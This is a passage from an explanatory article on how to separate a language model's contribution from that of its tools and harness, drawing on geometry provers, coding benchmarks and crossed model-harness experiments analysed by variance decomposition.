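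Results for AlphaGeometry also vary between papers. It solved 177 of the 409 problems in Duan and colleagues' test but only 112 in Zhu and colleagues' test, where it had a wider search and a shorter time limit. That difference of 65 problems is far larger than the 8-problem difference between Zhu's model and the heuristic.

AlphaGeometry2, the successor to AlphaGeometry, gives the strongest evidence that a learned model adds something. It solved all 30 problems in IMO-30, while its engine alone solved 15. When Zhu and colleagues drove the same engine with the heuristic, it solved 25, five fewer than the learned system, and increasing the attempts from 2,048 to 8,192 didn't raise the score. Two other learned systems, TongGeometry and SeedProver, also solved all 30.

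The models did not solve those five problems alone. AlphaGeometry2 uses several language models and runs many parallel searches that share proved facts. Chervonyi and colleagues tested how much the search matters on the 26 problems that the full system solved by adding extra points. A model limited to its single most probable proposal solved 2 of the 26. With 32 varied proposals and no search tree, models solved 9. The rest needed a harness that tried many sequences of points.

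General-purpose models have done much worse at choosing points. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose points for two engines, which solved 14 and 16 of the 30 problems alone. Each model solved 17 with either engine, well short of the 25 solved by adding random points to HAGeo's engine. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 100,000 synthetic problems solved 22. The engines and search budgets differ, so this doesn't prove that random points beat GPT-4o. Testing random points on the same engines with the same budgets would settle it, but Li and colleagues' table doesn't include that test.

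### The model without the engine

AlphaGeometry2's models learned from complete proofs, so Chervonyi and colleagues could also test them without the engine. They asked the models to write full proofs of the IMO problems, sampled 32 attempts per problem and checked every step. The paper's conclusion calls the models "quite capable" of generating full proofs, but its appendix reports that they could not produce complete proofs without further tuning. Most individual steps were valid, and few contained syntax errors.

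This fills the last cell of the table for IMO-30:

| | Engine off | Engine on |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry2's models | 0 | 30 |

The interaction is 30 − 15 − 0 + 0 = 15, so half of the problems needed both the engine and something to propose points. The rules in the first section split these 15 differently, crediting the models with 0 to 15 problems and the engine with 15 to 30.

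The heuristic solved 10 of the 15 problems, so only 5 needed anything better than a simple rule. These four cells can't show this, because an interaction of 15 shows only that the engine needs an operator, not that the operator has to be a language model.

In general, a model's contribution is relative to the best cheap operator of the same tool:

model's contribution = score with the model − score with the best cheap operator.

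AlphaGeometry2's models contribute 15 problems when the baseline is the tool with no operator, but only 5 when the baseline is the tool operated by the heuristic. A better heuristic could reduce the figure again, so any published contribution is best read as an upper limit that depends on how hard someone tried to find a good heuristic.

The scores with and without the model should come from the same tool, with the same computing budget, the same information about the task, and similar effort put into each. HAGeo was developed with the benefit of nearly two years of published work on AlphaGeometry, and its heuristic contains human knowledge of geometry that AlphaGeometry's model had to learn from synthetic examples. The heuristic is a good reason to doubt that olympiad geometry needs a neural network, but it doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's network learned nothing.

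### Why the row is often missing

Many papers don't report what the tool can do alone. A benchmark that ranks models has no obvious place for a run without a model, and someone has to write a program to operate the tool in the model's place. Good implementations of the tool may also be hard to find, as Sinha and colleagues complained about algebraic geometry provers. A researcher presenting a new model also has little to gain from a strong baseline.

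*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent that solves 44 of 50 IMO problems with an improved deduction engine. The researchers removed the agent's parts in turn. The score fell to 35 when the agent could no longer propose intermediate statements for the engine to prove, and to 20 when the harness stopped compressing the history of the run.

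All of these tests kept the language model, and the main tables have no row for the engine alone or for random points. InternGeometry can take up to 200 steps in each of 256 attempts, which allows up to 51,200 exchanges with the engine per problem. A heuristic allowed that many exchanges might solve many of the 44 problems. AlphaGeometry2's engine alone solves 16 of the same 50, but InternGeometry's engine has different rules, so we can't infer from that result how many it would solve alone.

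### When random choice is a poor baseline

Random choice works in geometry because the engine checks every proof. Adding a useless point wastes only a little computing time, and the operator can try another. A random operator for a customer service system might refund the wrong order, and nothing would stop it. A low score for that operator shows only that the task requires some judgment.

A random baseline can be too weak to distinguish between models. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models as players to balance a strategy game. The 8-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 both won every game against an opponent that picked uniformly at random from the legal moves. This shows that both can play, but not how much better the larger one is or whether either would beat a simple strategy.

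Random choice is a low baseline, but it is still worth testing because some models score below it. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025), random choice earned average rewards of 0.216, 0.047 and 0.015 in three versions of a task. LLaMA 3.1 8B did worse than random choice with some feedback methods. Programs trained on the task by reinforcement learning averaged above 0.9, so much higher rewards were possible.

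A fixed rule can fail as a baseline in the opposite way, by having too much knowledge of the task built in. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes a simulated back office where an agent uses thirteen tools for jobs such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and scheduling shipments. When the researchers inject no faults, a scripted agent with no language model solves the tasks in 6.6 calls on average and never exceeds its budget. Because the script has that knowledge built in, its success does not show that the model is unnecessary.

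The researchers build each customer request from templates that come with a planned sequence of tool calls. The script probably follows this plan, while a model has to work it out from the customer's message. The script's success shows that the tools are sufficient for the task, which is useful to know before blaming a model for failing. Measuring the model's contribution would require a script that also starts from the message, perhaps by matching keywords such as "refund" and "address" to tools.

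## What does giving the same tools to stronger and weaker models show?

A person choosing between two models usually wants to know which is better with tools. To find out, an experimenter can give both models the same tasks, harness, tools and budget of steps and tokens, and attribute the difference in their scores to the models. This compares the two cells in the "on" column of the four-cell table.

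In the calculator example, upgrading the model adds 40 points with the calculator and 20 without it, so a fixed-tool comparison attributes all 20 joint points to the model. The 40-point figure is right for someone who already has the calculator and is considering the upgrade, but it overstates how much better the stronger model is on its own.

### What has to stay the same

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should hold the whole harness constant, not just the list of tools. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air's density, temperature and speed constant so that only the wing differs between tests. Besides supplying the tools, the harness determines how a run's history is stored, what is dropped when the history gets too long, and how strictly the model's tool calls are read.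 A call with a stray comma, for example, fails in a strict harness but runs in a lenient one.

Some differences between the tools given to different models are hard to remove. OpenAI's interface rejects certain kinds of tool input that Google's accepts, so a harness that serves both companies' models has to either restrict each tool to inputs that both accept or keep two versions of it.

Harnesses also come with different built-in tools. To control for this, *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lets each task declare its tools and switches off any tool that only one harness offers. It measures the value of skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when it needs them. A harness with richer tools would otherwise seem to gain less from skills because it needed them less.

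Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models under each of four harnesses. They will test each pairing with no skill, with a hand-picked skill and with a library of skills to choose from, each with memory off and on, for a total of 3,168 runs. They have published the design but no results yet, and their estimates will be rough because their test suite has only four tasks so far. For now they rely on an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which hand-picked skills raised the average score by 16.6 points across 18 pairings of model and harness but lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks.

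### When the locked tool suits one model better

A fixed-tool comparison assumes that the tools suit every model equally. Developers increasingly train models on particular tools, so this is often false.

OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the model scores 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Mavrin (2026, *In harmony with gpt-oss*) searched the leaderboard's logs and found 860 calls to apply_patch, a file-editing tool that OpenAI had trained the model to use but that the leaderboard's harness did not offer.

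Mavrin then prompted the smaller gpt-oss-20b without tool definitions and saw which tools it tried to call anyway. Mavrin built a harness with those tools and the message format from the model's training. In this harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the tasks, against a published 60.7%. This is good evidence that the published score is real. It doesn't show how much of the larger model's 36-point gap comes from the missing tools, because Mavrin changed the tools and the format together and did not rerun the larger model.

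The gap is big enough to mislead anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of models. On the leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b trails Devstral Small 2, a model from the French company Mistral, by 30 points, but in the companies' own figures it trails by less than 6.

A newer model can be worse with a given tool than its predecessor. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling the editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. Pi rejected these calls, although the edits themselves were usually correct. Older Claude models didn't do this. In one user's session Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and forcing the calls to match the tool's definition eliminated the failures.

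Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains newer models inside Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, so training there would not discourage a model from inventing them. This is a guess about a private process, and the failure appeared only in some transcripts. But it may be impossible to find one editing tool that is neutral between vendors. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the bug, points out that Claude's editing tool searches for a passage and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models to use apply_patch.

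### Would each vendor's own tools be fairer?

An experimenter can instead give each model its own vendor's tools. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar software, does this and acknowledges that part of a gap between two models could then come from the tools. The choice matters only if these native tools help, and the evidence on that is mixed.

METR, an organization that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, normally uses two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe drafts several possible actions at each step and takes the one it rates highest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with the vendors' own coding agents by redrawing the set of tasks at random many times and counting how often each harness wins. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the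 draws, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the draws, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

Preliminary results in the same post suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either harness for both models would probably favor one of them. The tie may also be out of date. Ronacher recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to other harnesses' editing tools, unlike Opus 4.8.

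*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve agent harnesses. Models did better with the shared harness in 11 of 20 comparisons and with their vendor's own harness in the other 9, with large differences in both directions. On one task, both GPT models did clearly better under Codex, while two Claude models and Kimi did about equally well either way. When only shared harnesses were compared, stronger models seemed more sensitive to the choice of harness, but adding the vendors' harnesses removed that pattern. A poor fit between model and tool can therefore look like an effect of model strength.

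### Does the gain grow or shrink with strength?

A tool turns a failure into a success when the model would have failed the task without it, calls it correctly and uses the result well. Stronger models fail fewer tasks without the tool, which leaves fewer failures to fix, but they are better at calling tools and using the results. The gain can therefore be small for weak models because they can't use the tool, small for strong models because they don't need it, or largest for strong models because they use it best.

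All three patterns appear in one study. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen models 375 failures in online systems made of many small services, and asked which service had caused each one. In one arm, the agents had only Python and wrote their own analysis. The other three arms replaced Python with ready-made tools. The first had tools for looking up measurements, the second added tools for analysing them, and the third added tools for proposing a diagnosis. The table shows how often each model's first suggestion was right.

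| Model | Python only | Lookup | Lookup and analysis | Lookup, analysis and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

The best set of ready-made tools beat Python by 14 to 45 points for the three weaker models, but Qwen3.7-Plus did best with Python. Qwen3.7-Plus couldn't use Python when it had the ready-made tools, so the result shows that they helped it less than writing its own analysis did, not that they were useless to it.

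Adding the diagnosis tools produced the opposite trend, changing scores by −13.9, +4.1, +5.3 and +14.0 points from the weakest model to the strongest. Qwen3-8B, the weakest, called them in only 0.8% of runs, compared with 61.3%, 91.5% and 94.0% for the others. Its accuracy still fell, apparently because the longer list of tools disrupted its own search. Its runs also became longer and contained more malformed calls. Qwen3-32B called the tools but rejected nearly a third of their correct suggestions.

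The models also had to identify the kind of fault that had occurred. Adding the analysis tools improved those answers by 4.3, 4.9, 15.0 and 23.0 points, with stronger models again gaining more. Even within one study, then, whether tools help stronger models more depends on which tool is added and which answer is graded.

Weak models sometimes gain the most from a tool because it fixes the problem that makes them weak. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) added four command-line tools to agents that operate Android phones. GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest of the four models, gained 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another, and no other configuration changed by more than 1.4. The new tools handle quotation marks and special characters in commands, which agents often got wrong when they typed the commands themselves. These errors may explain both Codex's low starting score and its large gain.

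A tool can also contain a stronger model's work, so crediting a gain to the tool alone leaves out the model that built it. In *The Tool Illusion* (2026), models of different sizes wrote tools for agents that use websites. Only the agent running on GPT-5-nano, which was weaker than every model that wrote the tools, gained consistently. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built prompts, checks and small solver programs for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best set raised its average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

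### Why a mid-sized model gained most

In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) gives the most careful evidence on model size. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance, then ran nine open models in one harness on 500 SWE-bench tasks, in which the agents had to find the functions that a fix should change. All agents could search the code for text, and those in the main tool arm could also search by meaning and look up how parts of the code connect. The table shows the six Qwen3 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. An agent succeeds if its first ten answers include every function it should find. The last two columns are calculated from Bellam's scores.

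| Model | Basic tools | All tools | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | 1.77 | 6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | 0.71 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 0.75 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 0.44 | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 0.12 | 4% |

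Measured in points, the gain is largest for the 4B model and smallest for the 32B model. Bellam traced this to two opposing trends. With basic tools, the right code appeared on screen in 27% of the 1.7B model's runs, 37% of the 4B model's and 63% of the 32B model's. The extra tools raised those shares by about 23 percentage points for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest, which already found most of the code without them.

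Bellam tested whether models act on what they see by starting each run with a search result that pointed to the right code. As a share of the room for improvement, the resulting gains in correct answers were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, from the smallest model to the largest. Multiplying each share by the extra code that the tools revealed predicts gains of about 2, 6 and 2 points. The measured gains of 7.7, 10.1 and 2.6 points also peak in the middle, but the prediction is too low for the two smaller models, possibly because they overlook a single line more easily than a ranked list of candidates.

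The small gain at 32B also depends on the harness. When the agents worked through a plain command line, the 32B model found the right code by itself less than half as often, and its gain from the extra tools rose to 10.2 points. The reasoning setting also affects the gain, since letting the 4B model think at length before acting cut its gain from 10.1 points to 5.2.

Gemma 4 12B, from Google, gained only 1.2 points. In 55% of its runs the agent never submitted an answer, mostly because it reached the 30-step limit, so the small gain doesn't show that the model is strong enough to do without the tools. A fixed step limit, like a fixed tool, can suit some models and not others.

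### Points, odds and failures

Among the Qwen models, the 4B model gained most in points and removed the largest share of its failures, but the 0.6B model gained most in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

As in the calculator example, whether a tool favors the stronger model can depend on the scale used. In this invented case, a search engine raises a weaker model from 50% to 70% and a stronger one from 80% to 95%.

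| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20 | 15 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Failures removed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The weaker model gains more in points, while the stronger one gains more by the other two measures.

The disagreement arises because scores can't go above 100% or below 0%. The stronger model had only 20 points left to gain, so it could not have gained much more than the weaker one did. Dong and colleagues plan to report the share of failures removed alongside the gain in points, so that models with different starting scores are easier to compare. That share suits a user who has to clean up after each failure. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale equally, but near 0% or 100% a few tasks can change them a lot. The 0.6B model's log-odds gain of 1.77 reflects a rise from about 6 solved tasks in 500 to about 36.

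A conclusion is safer when the scales agree, as they do on the 32B model, which gained least in every column.

The way researchers measure model strength can also create a trend. If they rank models by their scores without the tool, luck in those scores will make the gain from the tool appear to shrink as models get stronger. Suppose two equally good models score 40% and 44% without a tool because of chance, and both score 60% with it. The seemingly stronger model gains 16 points and the other gains 20. Bellam avoids this by ordering the models by size.

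### What leaderboards suggest

Public leaderboards cover many more models than experiments do, but they provide only weak evidence on whether a tool helps stronger and weaker models equally. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool, WarpGrep, raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. These near-equal gains are weak evidence that a model's strength makes no difference, because the figures come from a leaderboard page by the company Morph, not from the researchers' own trial, and the six leading models on that leaderboard hardly differed in strength, scoring between 41.0% and 45.9% in a common harness. Zhang and colleagues treat a change in the ranking of two models as a sign of interaction, but gains that differ by at most 0.1 points can only reorder models that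 were already within 0.1 points of each other.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models under different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, a spread of 20 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% in open-source harnesses, a spread of 4.4 points. Better models might therefore depend less on their harness.

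These scores come from leaderboard entries and published reports, not a controlled trial, and Guo and colleagues warn that settings and retry budgets differ between them. The narrowing also depends heavily on one entry, the 33.6% from an early SWE-agent run dated June 2024. The other Sonnet scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points. Among the Opus scores, the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4, while the two Opus 4.5 scores differ by only 0.8 points.

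On other benchmarks the spread has not narrowed. Guo and colleagues found a median spread of 13.6 points across 20 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with Gemini 3.1 Pro ranging from 59.4% to 80.2%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses. Nine had spreads of 5.0 to 9.5 points, with no obvious relation to model strength. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 25.9% to 65.1%, mainly because it scored very low under two harnesses.

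### Measuring a tool in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on training compute, unlike the scales above, which describe the score. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the tool. The paper uses this common measure because tools, prompting methods and other improvements made after training help on different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in its summary of the paper that some of these improvements match 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost.

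Bellam's scores can illustrate how to calculate such a figure, using model size as a rough substitute for training compute. The 4B model scored 21.4% with all the tools. With basic tools, the 8B model scored 15.7% and the 14B model 28.2%, so a model with about 11 billion parameters and basic tools would probably match the 4B model's score. By this estimate, giving the 4B model all the tools instead of basic ones improves its score as much as making it about 2.7 times larger.

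The same calculation fails for the 14B model. It scored 35.4% with all the tools, which is higher than the 32B model scored without them, so no model in the family is large enough for the comparison. Extrapolating to larger models doesn't help, because the 32B model barely beat the 14B model when both had basic tools. On a curve that flat, even a small gain in score would correspond to a very large increase in model size.

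Bellam also tested directly whether tools could replace a larger model. Over 1,250 tasks, the 4B model with all the tools scored 4.6 points below the 32B model with basic tools, which did not meet Bellam's standard for equivalence. The gap varied with the prompt's wording, from 7.4 points under the main prompt to 0.4 under one of two paraphrases. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) likewise found that comparing tool use with reasoning alone makes the result more sensitive to wording. A compute-equivalent gain measured with a single prompt is therefore less precise than it appears.

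A later paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, uses the 2023 measure to predict how much such improvements will add over time, though its authors say that it contains a lot of guesswork. The measure works best for small or old models, because larger ones already exist to compare them with. Figures for the newest and largest models have to be extrapolated, since no larger model exists yet.

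## What does running every model with every harness show?

Comparing models under one harness shows which is better in that harness, but another harness might reverse the order. A crossed design runs every model under every harness on the same tasks, so the experimenter doesn't have to pick one harness. Five models and five harnesses give 25 combinations, and the experimenter usually runs each one several times because its score rarely comes out the same twice.

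To summarize such a table, researchers split each score into five parts:

score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The mean is the average of all the scores. A model's effect is its average across the harnesses minus the mean, and a harness's effect is its average across the models minus the mean. The interaction is a model-harness pair's average score minus the sum of the mean and the pair's two effects. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average.

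Effects above and below the mean cancel when added, so the method squares them first. It then sums the squared model effects, harness effects, interactions and noise separately over all runs. If every model-harness pair has the same number of runs, these four sums add up exactly to the sum of the squared distances of the scores from the mean. Dividing each of the four sums by that total gives its share of the variance.

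In the four-cell calculator example, the model effects are 15 points, the calculator effects 20 and the interactions 5. Their squares are 225, 400 and 25, which total 650, so the calculator accounts for 62% of the variance, the model for 35% and the interaction for 4%. Yet the joint points make up 20 of the 70 gained. Squaring reduces the share of small effects, so a small interaction share doesn't mean the interaction can be ignored.

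### Twenty-five pairings on medical tasks

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. The 107 tasks covered clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, work with clinical data files, and hospital administration through a web browser. Each model-harness pair attempted every task three times, for 8,025 runs. All the models ran on the same local servers with a one-hour limit per task. Each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, except for a few settings that would have stopped it from finishing.

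The table gives the share of variance within each kind of task, and the average of the four.

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data files | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

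On average, the model accounts for 58% of the variance, and the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter. The harness matters most for patient histories, which are too long for the model to read at once, so how the harness searches and stores text makes a difference.

Some of the interaction is probably noise, because each pair's average rests on only three runs and the calculation counts any luck left in that average as interaction. With five models, five harnesses and three runs, luck alone would produce an interaction share about a third the size of the noise share (16/50, the ratio of their degrees of freedom). That accounts for about 6 of the interaction's 12 points on average and almost 13 of its 14 points on the data-file tasks, so those tasks provide hardly any evidence that some harnesses suit some models better.

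The differences between harnesses came mostly from whether the agent delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues checked this for ten combinations of model and task type, using the calculations and patient histories. In eight of the ten, harness scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the questions that every harness answered, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. With Qwen3.6-35B, for example, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Such differences are weak evidence of how well a harness helps a model think.

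The researchers also built their own harness, in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. One switch hid the tools, so the model had to search for one and then call it through a general-purpose command. Qwen3.6-35B found the tools but tried to call them by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of its 96 calculation runs, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on all four kinds of task. The tools were the same in both arms, so the whole loss came from how the harness presented them.

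### The best harness for one model can be the worst for another

In each of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, an agent has to run the code behind a published research paper and report a result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested three models on these tasks, each with the OpenCode and CORE-Agent harnesses and its vendor's own harness.

| Model | Vendor's harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
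|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Moving from OpenCode to CORE-Agent raises Opus 4.6's score by 17.9 points and lowers GPT-5.4's by 33.3, an interaction of 51.2 points. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, but in Codex CLI the same change in setting changed the result by only one task. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent runs from 36% to 66%, and the one for Opus 4.6 starts at 91%.

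For these two models and the two shared harnesses, the model accounts for 43% of the variance in the published scores, the interaction between model and harness for 52%, and the harness for just 5%. The 5% reflects only the harness's average effect across the two models, so it doesn't show that the choice of harness changes GPT-5.4's score by a third of the benchmark.

The run logs suggest what went wrong. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but when the agent had abandoned the code and used the chart instead, the answer was right only about half the time.

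Two harnesses can also get equal scores by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the two harnesses disagreed on 12 tasks and shared only one of their seven failures, about the overlap expected if the failures were unrelated. Nadgir and colleagues found no task that Opus 4.5 failed in all of its harnesses, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. However, each model-harness pair in this comparison was run only once, so some of the disagreement is random variation that would also appear between two runs of the same harness.

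They conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable", because the harness limits the available routes to a solution and the model determines how well it follows them. The crossed table supports this, since the amount CORE-Agent adds varies by model.

### A 28-point gap that includes a change of tools

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions before running five models under three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest harness was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a full plan before it started.

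Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that harnesses affect all models equally. Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less for stronger models. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank with model strength, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model was as sensitive to the harness as the weakest. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

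Starace left out the runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, so the 28-point gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of the harness's structure. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The faults occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the omitted runs may also have been harder than average.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore combine the effects of structure and tools, and that only the comparison between the other two isolates structure. The other two raised Opus's log-odds of success over ReAct by nearly the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29. Their structures are quite different, so similar gains are what we would expect if the shared tools caused most of the improvement. The experiment can't rule out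 the alternative, that any planning at all helps Opus.

### A harness share of 1.5%

A much larger experiment found almost no harness effect. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions. They report that the model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%.

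These figures come from a different calculation than the one above. Ríos-García and colleagues first quizzed each model on the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain. They estimated its ability from the answers using item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task, the harness and the amount of detail in the prompt.

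The 41.4% and the 58% can't be compared directly. The 41.4% is the share belonging to reasoning ability, and it includes differences in how well models suit particular domains, because the quiz gives every model a separate ability in every domain. Task breadth accounts for another 30.1%. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before splitting the variance, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't appear in their total. "Explained" variance also leaves out whatever the statistical model failed to predict.

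The harness share of 1.5% comes from comparing two harnesses, ReAct and a loop that uses structured tool calls. Both gave the models the same tools, and they differ mainly in how the model writes a request. That choice mattered little for these models, but the comparison did not test harnesses that manage memory, verify answers or split up the work.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude more broadly that better harnesses alone can't repair the agents' poor scientific reasoning. In a stronger intervention, they pasted steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's history. In routine computational work, one or two steps were enough to beat the baseline. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. This result supports the conclusion better than the variance share does, but the experiment tests only help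 with content, not the other things a harness can do.

### Why the shares disagree

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model. They ran a crossed experiment with three models on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair. The harnesses ranged from a bare loop to one that compresses the history, retries failed calls, checks its own steps and can return to an earlier state.

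| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The harness accounts for 88% of the variance between these nine averages, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%, nearly the reverse of the medical result. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built the three harnesses to be different, so the models couldn't account for much of the variance. They restrict their claim to models of similar ability and don't present the size of the effect as universal.

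The same dependence appears within a single study. Across all five models in *MedicalHarness*, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task. When Wang and colleagues kept only their three main models, changing the harness moved scores more on the patient histories. In CORE-Bench, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in the comparison with GPT-5.4 raises the harness share from 5% to 37%, although the two harnesses, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, are unchanged.

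In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized the practice of splitting the variation in a trait into a share for genes and a share for environment, then treating the shares as the strength of the causes. *Diversity and its causes*, an account of Lewontin's work, quotes him as writing that the split depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". If everyone grows up in nearly the same environment, the environment's share is small, even if a different environment would change the trait greatly. The same argument applies to models and harnesses.

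Lewontin's objection also applies to individual scores. When the model writes the query and the harness runs the search, the agent's score can't be meaningfully divided between them. Similarly, we can divide a wall between two men by counting the bricks each one laid, but not if one mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks.

The philosopher Northcott extends the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. For someone choosing a harness, this means a share doesn't predict the effect of a change. The table's cells show how many points a particular switch would add to each model, which can't be worked out from a 12% harness share. Shares are useful for the narrower purpose of describing how much the scores in one table vary across models and across harnesses.

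### Ranking systems and ranking models

A leaderboard reader may want to know whether the best-scoring model would still rank first in another harness, even when nobody wants to divide credit between the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to measure how much a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. The paper analyzes public results that include nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), with 54 models and 13 harnesses.

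Reliability here is the variance the reader cares about divided by that variance plus the variance from anything else that could change the ranking, so it runs from 0 to 1. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (one model in one harness) and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

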